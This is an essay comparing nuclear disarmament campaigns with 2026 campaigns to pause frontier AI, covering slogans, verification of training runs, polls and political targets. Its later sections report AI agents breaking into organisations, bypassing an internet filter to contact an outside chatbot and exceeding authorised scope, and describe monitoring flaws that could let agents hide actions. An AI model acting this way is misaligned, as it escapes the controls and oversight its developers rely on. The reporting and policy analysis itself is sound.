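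Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has a broader reply. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that he compared AI companies that call the risks fake with the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. Businesses have usually played down the dangers of what they sell. The Common Dreams commentary quotes Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The writer took this as proof of cynicism, though Altman said it months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no AI company to promote.

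The charge is a weak account of what the researchers believe but a stronger reason to examine what their companies ask for, since a person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the regulations that suit their employer. Sinofsky's objection also has some force, because a company can slow down without a treaty, as OpenAI did for a time that summer. The signatories answer that a company that stops alone falls behind. For a pause campaign, the most useful witnesses are people like Bengio, who runs a non-profit, and those who have given up money to speak.

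### Experts who reject the danger

Nuclear scientists were divided too. The physicist Edward Teller pressed for the hydrogen bomb and gave damaging evidence against Oppenheimer in 1954. He debated Pauling on television in 1958, arguing that the danger from fallout was very small, and told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban would harm American security. But he did not deny that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, and although he and Pauling disputed the effects of fallout, scientists could measure the fallout itself.

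AI researchers disagree about whether the main danger exists. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who has called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterous". LeCun took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* ("The 'godfathers of AI' worry that the technology will undergo a dangerous 'explosion'"). In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time for institutions to adapt.

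Other critics want AI regulated but reject warnings of extinction. After the 2023 pause letter, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it distracted from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. Gebru had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, though she says she was fired and Google says she resigned. A campaign like Irreplaceable could recruit such critics more easily than one that asks supporters to believe AI could cause extinction.

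Expert disagreement did not prevent the test ban. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 despite Teller's testimony, because Kennedy wanted it and had scientific advisers and military chiefs who would support it. Pause campaigners have more eminent scientists on their side than most movements do, but in 2026 President Trump has sided with the sceptics. RadarOnline reports that he has said the deaths predicted from AI "won't happen".

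## Concrete demands: from the test ban to an AI freeze

By the autumn of 2026, a person alarmed by Coxon's resignation could support any of half a dozen demands, from a promise by chief executives to a ban on new data centres. Anti-nuclear campaigners had plenty of demands too, but the two that drew the most support in America were to stop testing and to freeze the arms race. Both were concrete, which made them easy to support and awkward for governments to ignore. How concrete a demand is depends on five things:

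- whether a stranger could repeat it after hearing it once;
- whether some person or body has the power to grant it;
- whether anyone could check that the other side was complying;
- whether it binds rivals alike;
- whether granting it would reduce the danger.

Few demands do well on all five criteria. "Abolish war" is easy to repeat, but no one has the power to grant it. Two governments could agree to limit the weight their missiles can lift, and could verify compliance, but few people would march for that.

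### Stopping the tests

"Stop the tests" was easy to remember, and three governments had carried out nearly all the tests.

Those governments granted a ban only on the tests that each could detect without entering the other's territory. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, as an American weather plane did after the first Soviet test in 1949. An underground explosion shakes the ground, but in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and by early 1963 was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. The treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests and provided for no inspections.

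The treaty bound its signatories alike, and it removed most of the danger from fallout but little of the danger from the weapons.

### Forsberg's Call

Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" (1980) proposed that the two superpowers adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Forsberg recalled that the statement brought many peace groups together around one idea.

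Peace groups in the 1970s had often campaigned against one weapon at a time, such as the B-1 bomber. The Nation quotes Forsberg's view that most people avoided such campaigns because they involved "technical and quantitative arguments" and unilateral measures. Opponents of the B-1 had to explain why it was worse than the bombers already flying, and why the United States should give it up while the Soviet Union kept building. Supporters of a mutual freeze did not have to explain either.

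Forsberg's proposed freeze also suited the balance of forces in 1980. The American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would fall behind by stopping, and she stressed that her proposal would preserve this parity. In 1964 the United States had proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, but the Soviet Union, then far behind, had refused to make its inferiority permanent.

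Production was the hardest part of the Freeze to verify. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images and detect most tests with seismographs, but neither method could show what happened inside a warhead factory. Supporters replied that a complete halt would be easier to police than a limit, because one new missile would prove a violation, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit would have to count every missile.

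After western Massachusetts backed the Freeze with 59 per cent of the vote, nine states voted on it in November 1982, and only Arizona rejected it. It passed in California with 52 per cent. These votes showed that people understood and liked the demand, but voters could not grant it. The California measure required the governor to write to the president, urging him to propose a verifiable freeze to the Soviet Union.

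Congress had more power but did not use it. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 in favor of a resolution that Reagan supported. By May 1983 opponents of the freeze had proposed an alternative, the build-down, in which each side would scrap two old warheads for every new one. The Federation of American Scientists reported that an attempt to substitute it for the freeze failed by 190 to 229. The House passed the freeze resolution that May by 278 to 149, but it had no legal force, and later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate set the freeze aside in October. Members of Congress could vote for both the freeze and the MX because a freeze would start only if the president negotiated one.

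### Two objections to the Freeze

Neither the American nor the Soviet government ever adopted the Freeze, so it failed if a demand is judged by whether it wins what it names. Its defenders can reasonably answer that it gave a very large coalition something to agree on, and that Reagan offered talks partly to weaken support for it. By that standard, campaigners should value a demand partly for the lesser concessions it might bring.

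The freeze's popularity did not make the issue urgent by itself. Polls showed at least 70 per cent support for a mutual freeze. The share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most important problem nearly quadrupled between July and December 1983, to 24 per cent, but this was probably because of the television film *The Day After*.

Schwartz and Derber (1989) raise a more basic objection in *The Nuclear Seduction*, that the Freeze would not have made nuclear war less likely. They had set out to defend the peace movement's analysis and changed their minds. Both superpowers had been able to destroy each other since the 1960s, so neither a freeze nor even a 90 per cent cut would have made a war much less terrible. The danger came from conflicts in the developing world, where leaders knowingly took risks that could have led to nuclear war. Schwartz and Derber call the fixation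 on hardware "weaponitis" and compare it to a drunk searching for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

A campaign that wants a concrete demand will tend to focus on missiles, because they are easier to count than reckless decisions. But the authors allowed some exceptions. In a 1992 preface they welcomed the removal of battlefield nuclear weapons from ships and ground troops, because those weapons were under weak central control. They also accepted that smaller arsenals might lower the risk of an accidental launch. Their argument gives too little weight to another benefit, which is that negotiations about weapons can ease the hostility that leads to crises.

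A limit on computing power could also target what is easy to measure and miss the harm, which may come from what companies allow existing models to do. But the nuclear Freeze would have left both the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads. For people who fear superintelligence, a halt to AI development in 2026 would be much better timed, because it would come before anyone had built it.

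### What the AI campaigns ask for

The 2023 pause letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. Its early signatories included Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI (Fortune, 2023). The demand was easy to explain, and the pause had an end date. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took to train, so outsiders had no measure of "more powerful".

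The October 2025 statement replaced the fixed period with two conditions, public support and scientific agreement on safety. It did not specify who should impose the ban on superintelligence or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

Stop the AI Race wants the chief executive of every major laboratory to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". This conditional demand attracted Sloan, who would have skipped a march about AI being bad in general. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that Trazzi chose a request he thought company leaders and staff could support, and that leaving out the details of a pause helped him build a larger coalition.

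Some company leaders have come close to agreeing. In January 2026, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and he replied, "I think so." The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow or pause if systems existed to verify that other leading developers were doing the same. But Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported after the July march that the companies had not responded directly to the group.

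Even if every chief executive made the promise, they could all keep it without anyone pausing. They would still have to agree on a starting date and on what counts as credible, and it is not clear that they may legally do so. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal deal to slow development.

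"Freeze AI Now" is the easiest of the demands to repeat. Irreplaceable recalls the Central Park march of 1982 on its walkout page, but on the day "freeze" meant different things in different cities. Organisers in Boston wanted development frozen until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight, Boston 25 News reported. Protesters in Denver called for a statewide moratorium. Denver7 reported that they rallied outside the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity companies and has no authority over the training of AI models.

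The data-centre bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 is much more specific. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, it would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until a comprehensive federal AI law lifts the halt. That law would have to ensure that AI is safe, workers share in the gains, and data centres do not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Congress could pass the bill, and building sites are easy to see, but companies could still train new models in their existing data centres.

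In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that this describes models already on sale, since a system can match people at many tasks without outperforming them at every one.

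Treaty proposals go furthest. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed that the United States and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models that would last until both countries could ensure that leading AI systems would stay under human control.

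The table rates the main demands by their effect on the danger of superintelligence in particular.

| Demand | Easy to repeat? | Who could grant it? | Can others check it? | Binds rivals alike? | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Yes | Laboratories or governments | Barely, since GPT-4's scale was secret | Yes, if all laboratories joined | Short delay |
| Ban on superintelligence (2025) | Yes | Governments together | Only with an agreed definition | Yes, if worldwide | Large, if it held |
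| Stop the AI Race's conditional pause | Yes | Chief executives, if the law allows | Not without inspections | Yes | Depends on how long the pause lasts |
| Freeze AI Now | Yes | Unclear | Depends on what must stop | Unclear | Unclear |
| Data-centre moratorium | Yes | Congress | Easily | Only American sites, plus export controls | Delay |
| Treaty with computing limits | Not in detail | The United States, China and others | Partly, with inspectors | Yes | Large at first, then less as methods improve |

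A freeze that applies equally to everyone can still favor whoever is ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. The Soviet Union made a similar objection in 1964. Forsberg could propose that the superpowers stop where they were because they were evenly matched, but AI companies are not.

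### What counts as frontier development

Most treaty proposals define frontier development by computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the training time. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would reach 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, 10^25 in under 12 days and 10^27 in a little over three years.

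The choice of limit therefore matters, and proposals differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggests a cap of 10^27, a thousand times higher. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25. PauseAI proposes an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve new training runs above a certain size. One version of its text gives a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as an example of that size, which OpenAI's GPT-2 had passed in 2019.

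A fixed limit on training operations would soon become outdated, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that if governments controlled only computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, as narrowly as possible, while still allowing useful specialised models. A ban on certain research is much harder to explain on a placard than a ban on large training runs, and harder to check.

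### Detecting a training run

Test explosions have become much easier to detect since 1963. The monitoring network set up for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests uses seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radiation sensors. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, though the explosion was under a kiloton, less than a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

A training run sends out no comparable signal. Outside observers can see a large building, its power lines and the heat it gives off, and can trace deliveries of chips. These signs show that a company has a lot of computing power, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the site, its records, or monitoring features built into the chips. Checking an AI freeze would therefore be more like checking the nuclear Freeze's ban on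 warhead production than checking a test ban.

Inspectors enforcing an AI freeze would have some advantages. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and big training runs last weeks or months. A developer could avoid detection by spreading the work over many small sites, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that governments may also want to prohibit research on decentralised training. It discusses having an international authority employ inspectors to check whether researchers were working on prohibited topics, but doesn't specify exactly which research governments should prohibit.

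Late detection could also do more harm under an AI freeze than under a test ban. One secret nuclear test would rarely have given a superpower a decisive lead, but one secret training run might produce the system the treaty is meant to prevent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead longer than the initial gap suggests. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond.

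In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the argument applies to any treaty that limits training while letting countries accumulate chips. The data-centre bill would limit the growth of computing power, at least in the United States, so it and a cap on training would complement each other.

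### What pollsters asked

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but far fewer want to stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The options described the pace of development and did not mention any policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down.

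Support remains high when pollsters describe a specific bill. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it. The firm published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning is unlikely to have affected them.

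Data centres are also unpopular. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which about two-thirds of respondents opposed building new ones in the United States, and an even larger share opposed them in their own communities. This opposition helps the data-centre bill but is weak evidence of support for a pause on training.

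A poll's wording can make caution look more popular than it would be in an actual trade-off. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred "a careful approach" that managed risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people would choose to be careless, and the pollsters did not mention that being careful might mean falling behind. In the 1980s, support for the Freeze fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose the Soviet Union could cheat. A poll on an AI treaty would be more informative if it asked whether people would still support a pause even with imperfect checks on China.

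In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72 per cent of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The 2026 figures come from different questions, so they do not show whether opinion has changed since.

### Is "pause" a good slogan?

Some people who want a pause think "pause" is a bad slogan because it describes a procedure and leaves people to work out what would stop, for how long and why they should care. Many people already favour slowing down, and messages about jobs do better than messages about extinction. These supporters think campaigners should talk about the injustice of a few companies imposing a risk on everyone, or just say that the technology is dangerous, and negotiate a pause once they have public support.

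Others reply that campaigns against genetically modified crops and geoengineering rejected the technology outright and still won. A word like "injustice" also sounds left-wing to many Americans and could drive away conservatives, whom the Freeze attracted early but later lost.

Lovely has come to think that even a pause is too little to ask for. In Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, he writes that "build a pause button" was his main policy recommendation for most of the time he was writing his book, because it seemed impossible to object to. He now wants to stop the companies' attempt to replace human labour altogether. "Stop" is a clearer slogan, but the CBS survey suggests it would have far fewer supporters, at least if people took it to mean stopping all AI.

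The anti-nuclear movement used slogans that were simpler than the policies it promoted. British marchers chanted "Ban the bomb", but the treaty they helped to bring about banned only some nuclear tests. The American campaign put "Freeze" on its banners and could show Forsberg's text to any politician who asked what it meant. An AI campaign could likewise march under "Freeze AI" while asking Congress for a specific bill, provided its local branches asked for the same one.

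## Decision-makers: governments then, companies and governments now

Only Congress can pass the data-centre bill, and only chief executives can make the promise that Stop the AI Race wants. Choosing a demand therefore also means choosing a target, the person or body whose decision a campaign tries to change. A good target has three properties:

- it can grant the demand;
- the public can punish or reward it;
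- campaigners can name it, so that supporters know whose decision it is.

Governments controlled nuclear weapons, and Western governments usually had all three properties. Private companies develop frontier AI, and critics of the nuclear comparison, such as Gibbons, doubt that the public has any leverage over them.

### Presidents, commissioners and cabinets

An American president was close to an ideal target for a campaign against nuclear tests. Eisenhower stopped American testing in 1958 on his own authority. In June 1963 Kennedy, who expected to run for reelection the next year, announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. But elections were an unreliable way to press a president. In 1956 the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily to Eisenhower, who stopped them two years later.

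The Atomic Energy Commission was harder to reach. It ran the tests and told the public whether they were safe. The president appointed its five commissioners, so voters could not remove them. The commission kept much of what it knew secret, and took almost a year after the Bravo test to publish an account of how far the fallout had spread. Politicians did occasionally punish a commissioner. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953 to 1958, had played down fallout and presided over the case against Oppenheimer. When Eisenhower nominated him as commerce secretary, the Senate rejected him in June 1959 by 49 votes to 46, though some senators were also angry about an electricity contract.

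The cabinets of NATO countries could refuse missiles on their own soil, and voters could throw those cabinets out. But in March 1983 West German voters kept Helmut Kohl in office, and in June British voters re-elected Margaret Thatcher over a Labour Party that had promised to refuse the missiles. Governments with weaker majorities gave more ground. The Danish parliament suspended the country's payments towards the deployment in December 1982. The Dutch cabinet put off its decision until November 1985 and then accepted 48 missiles, but the INF Treaty was signed before any of them arrived. Voters could put pressure on all these governments, but the governments gave ground only when losing a few votes could defeat them.

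Governments could hide nuclear decisions altogether. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Parliament learned of it more than a year later. In the 1970s successive governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's submarine missiles, before telling Parliament in January 1980.

Western voters also had no say over the Soviet government, and Soviet citizens had very little. When a small group in Moscow founded an independent peace organisation in June 1982, the authorities harassed its members and confined its founder, Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. American campaigners could ask their president to propose a mutual halt, but it would also need Soviet agreement.

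### Counting the companies

In the autumn of 2026, five American companies were developing the most capable AI models: OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic under Dario Amodei, Google under Sundar Pichai, Meta under Mark Zuckerberg, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, under Elon Musk. By the end of 1964, five states had tested a nuclear weapon. Frontier AI is therefore about as concentrated as nuclear weapons were then, and its decision-makers are just as easy to name.

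The supply chain is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, although Google relies largely on its own. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A few cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, rent out much of the computing power. A government that wanted to stop a training run could pressure any of these suppliers, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. But the public buys nothing from TSMC or ASML, so protesters could influence them only through governments.

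Open-weight models are the best evidence for the claim that AI is diffuse. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can run or modify it and nobody can recall the copies. The leading ones in September 2026 were Chinese. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported Xiaomi's claim that its own model scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models.

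On that index, the best open model scored about a fifth below the leader. The claim that AI development is spread across many developers is therefore right about capabilities the leaders have already passed, which no campaign can now control, but mostly wrong about the next advance. Chinese companies are easy to identify, but only the Chinese government can make them stop. If their models catch up, campaigners will be able to influence a smaller share of frontier development than they can now.

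### What protest does to a company

Of the three properties, being open to reward or punishment by the public is the hardest to find in a company. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders could not remove him even if protesters won them over.

Walker, Martin and McCarthy (2008), in *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy*, used protests that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1990 to study why protesters use different tactics against different institutions. They looked at how vulnerable each kind of target was and how it could repress protest, help it along or make it routine. A state can do all three through police, elections, hearings and march permits, while a company has fewer such tools. In a 2006 conference version, Walker, Martin and McCarthy reported that a narrower range of groups protested against companies and universities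 than against the state, but that these groups used more varied and much less conventional tactics.

The sit-ins that began in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960 show why people use such tactics against businesses. Black students sat at a Woolworth's lunch counter that served only white customers. Regular customers stayed away, the store lost about $200,000, and its managers agreed to integrate the counter. AI pause campaigners have mostly held orderly marches, which are better suited to pressuring governments. A march past OpenAI's office does not reduce the company's sales. However, the study describes which tactics protesters chose, not which ones worked.

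Brayden King and Sarah Soule measured how protests affected share prices in a 2007 study, described in BYU News' *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines*. They examined 342 protests against listed American companies between 1962 and 1990, including 38 about nuclear threats and safety. For each protest, they used the way the company's shares normally moved with the market to predict how the shares would perform, then compared that with their actual performance from 20 days before the protest to five days after it. On average, the shares did about 1 per cent worse than predicted, but only 0.4 per cent worse when the researchers excluded protests that coincided with other company news, such as a merger or an earnings report.

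Shares did four to six percentage points worse when protesters raised labour or consumer issues. Each additional paragraph of New York Times coverage was associated with a further fall of 0.1 percentage points. The size of the crowd, the number of organisations behind the protest and the presence of a boycott made no detectable difference.

That is partly good news for AI campaigns, whose crowds are small. But share prices fell less at companies that the press had already covered heavily, probably because investors learned little from one more protest, and few companies get more coverage than OpenAI or Google. The findings also suggest that protests about jobs would hurt share prices more than protests about extinction. However, a company depends directly on its own workers, and most people who might lose their jobs to AI work elsewhere. At an AI company, the equivalent of a discontented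 workforce is discontented researchers. A fall in the share price is not a concession, and King and Soule did not test whether the companies changed their behaviour.

Anti-nuclear campaigners also tried to change a company's behaviour. In 1986 the pressure group INFACT called a boycott of General Electric, which made components for nuclear weapons as well as light bulbs and refrigerators. By 1993 the company had left the weapons business, and INFACT claimed victory. The end of the Cold War had also given General Electric reasons to leave, and the government gave the work to other contractors.

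Targeting a company can help a campaign even when only a government can grant its demand. ZNetwork's *A Winning Strategy for the Left* argues that politicians rarely pass progressive reforms that large companies oppose, so the quickest way to change policy is to make opposition expensive for the companies. This argument fit AI poorly in September 2026, when OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and President Trump was refusing them.

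### What prompted the pauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their work in 2026. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run with outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for several weeks. It did so after discovering that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI announced on 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

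OpenAI's broadest pause came a month later, shortly after the small San Francisco rally that Torrez covered on 17 September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. It then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

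Each time, the reported cause was something the models had done. None of these accounts mentions protesters, but that is weak evidence because decision-makers seldom credit them. Still, an escape three days after a rally of two dozen people is a far more plausible cause than the rally. Government pressure may also have played a part, since Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach earlier that month.

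The September pause lasted 11 days at most. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

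### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right."

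Three days later Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump was blunter, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

If anything outside Anthropic influenced the timing of the essay, it was Coxon and his former colleagues more than any march. Amodei also promised much less than a pause. Evaluators inside a company can report that a training run is dangerous, but they cannot stop it unless the company lets them. The second step would require competitors to agree on their pace, which is the sort of agreement that consumers allege is illegal in their lawsuit against the companies.

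Anthropic's record is a reason to doubt such commitments. In February 2026, seven months before the essay, it dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The companies promise to watch in particular for models that help with cyberattacks or with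 biological or chemical weapons, or that enter technical systems in unintended ways. The last item seems to respond to the agent incidents. The four layers do not limit how fast a company may build.

The accord is voluntary. Mondaq notes that it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

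The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as coming amid rising concern about AI safety and growing calls for regulation. On this reading, public pressure helped produce the accord, and the government responded with something milder than its critics wanted, much as Reagan did with the Freeze. Trump had moved in a stricter direction in June by ordering a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

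CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after the companies met with the administration on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Campaigners can check whether a company has hired an auditor far more easily than whether it is training a model.

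The accord could also gain legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering making it binding. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into several AI companies. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so if a company publicly promises an audit and does not carry it out, the commission could in principle treat the promise as deceptive. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is studying how existing liability laws apply to AI. But he has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, so he is an unlikely ally for a pause.

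### Laws already in force

Legislators have more formal power over AI companies than any customer does, and several state legislatures have used some of it. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI.

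The European Union can go further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but the company could still train the model elsewhere.

Street protest had little to do with any of these laws. The European Commission proposed its act in April 2021, two years before PauseAI existed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the legislature then passed a milder one that drew on a report by experts he had appointed. The laws still help campaigners, because a state legislator is easier to reach than Altman or Trump, and an incident report gives a regulator a reason to ask questions. But they govern how companies develop and sell models, and amending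 them to halt development would need a new political majority. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

### Do voluntary pauses take away the target?

If companies pause on their own, some people will conclude that the companies are behaving responsibly and that protest is unnecessary. Meyer saw the same thing happen to the anti-nuclear movement once governments started to negotiate. A voluntary pause also lets the company decide when the pause starts, what it covers and when it ends.

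The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a useful case because no treaty required it and either side could end it. The campaign against testing continued during the moratorium, with SANE filling Madison Square Garden in May 1960 and still asking for a treaty. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the return of fallout gave people a new reason to protest, and Women Strike for Peace held its first action two months later.

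Before its first new nuclear test, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. OpenAI ended its pause by resuming training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, and outsiders had no way to see the restart. On 20 October, people at more than 50 sites had walked out to demand a freeze, and some of them had stood outside OpenAI's headquarters.

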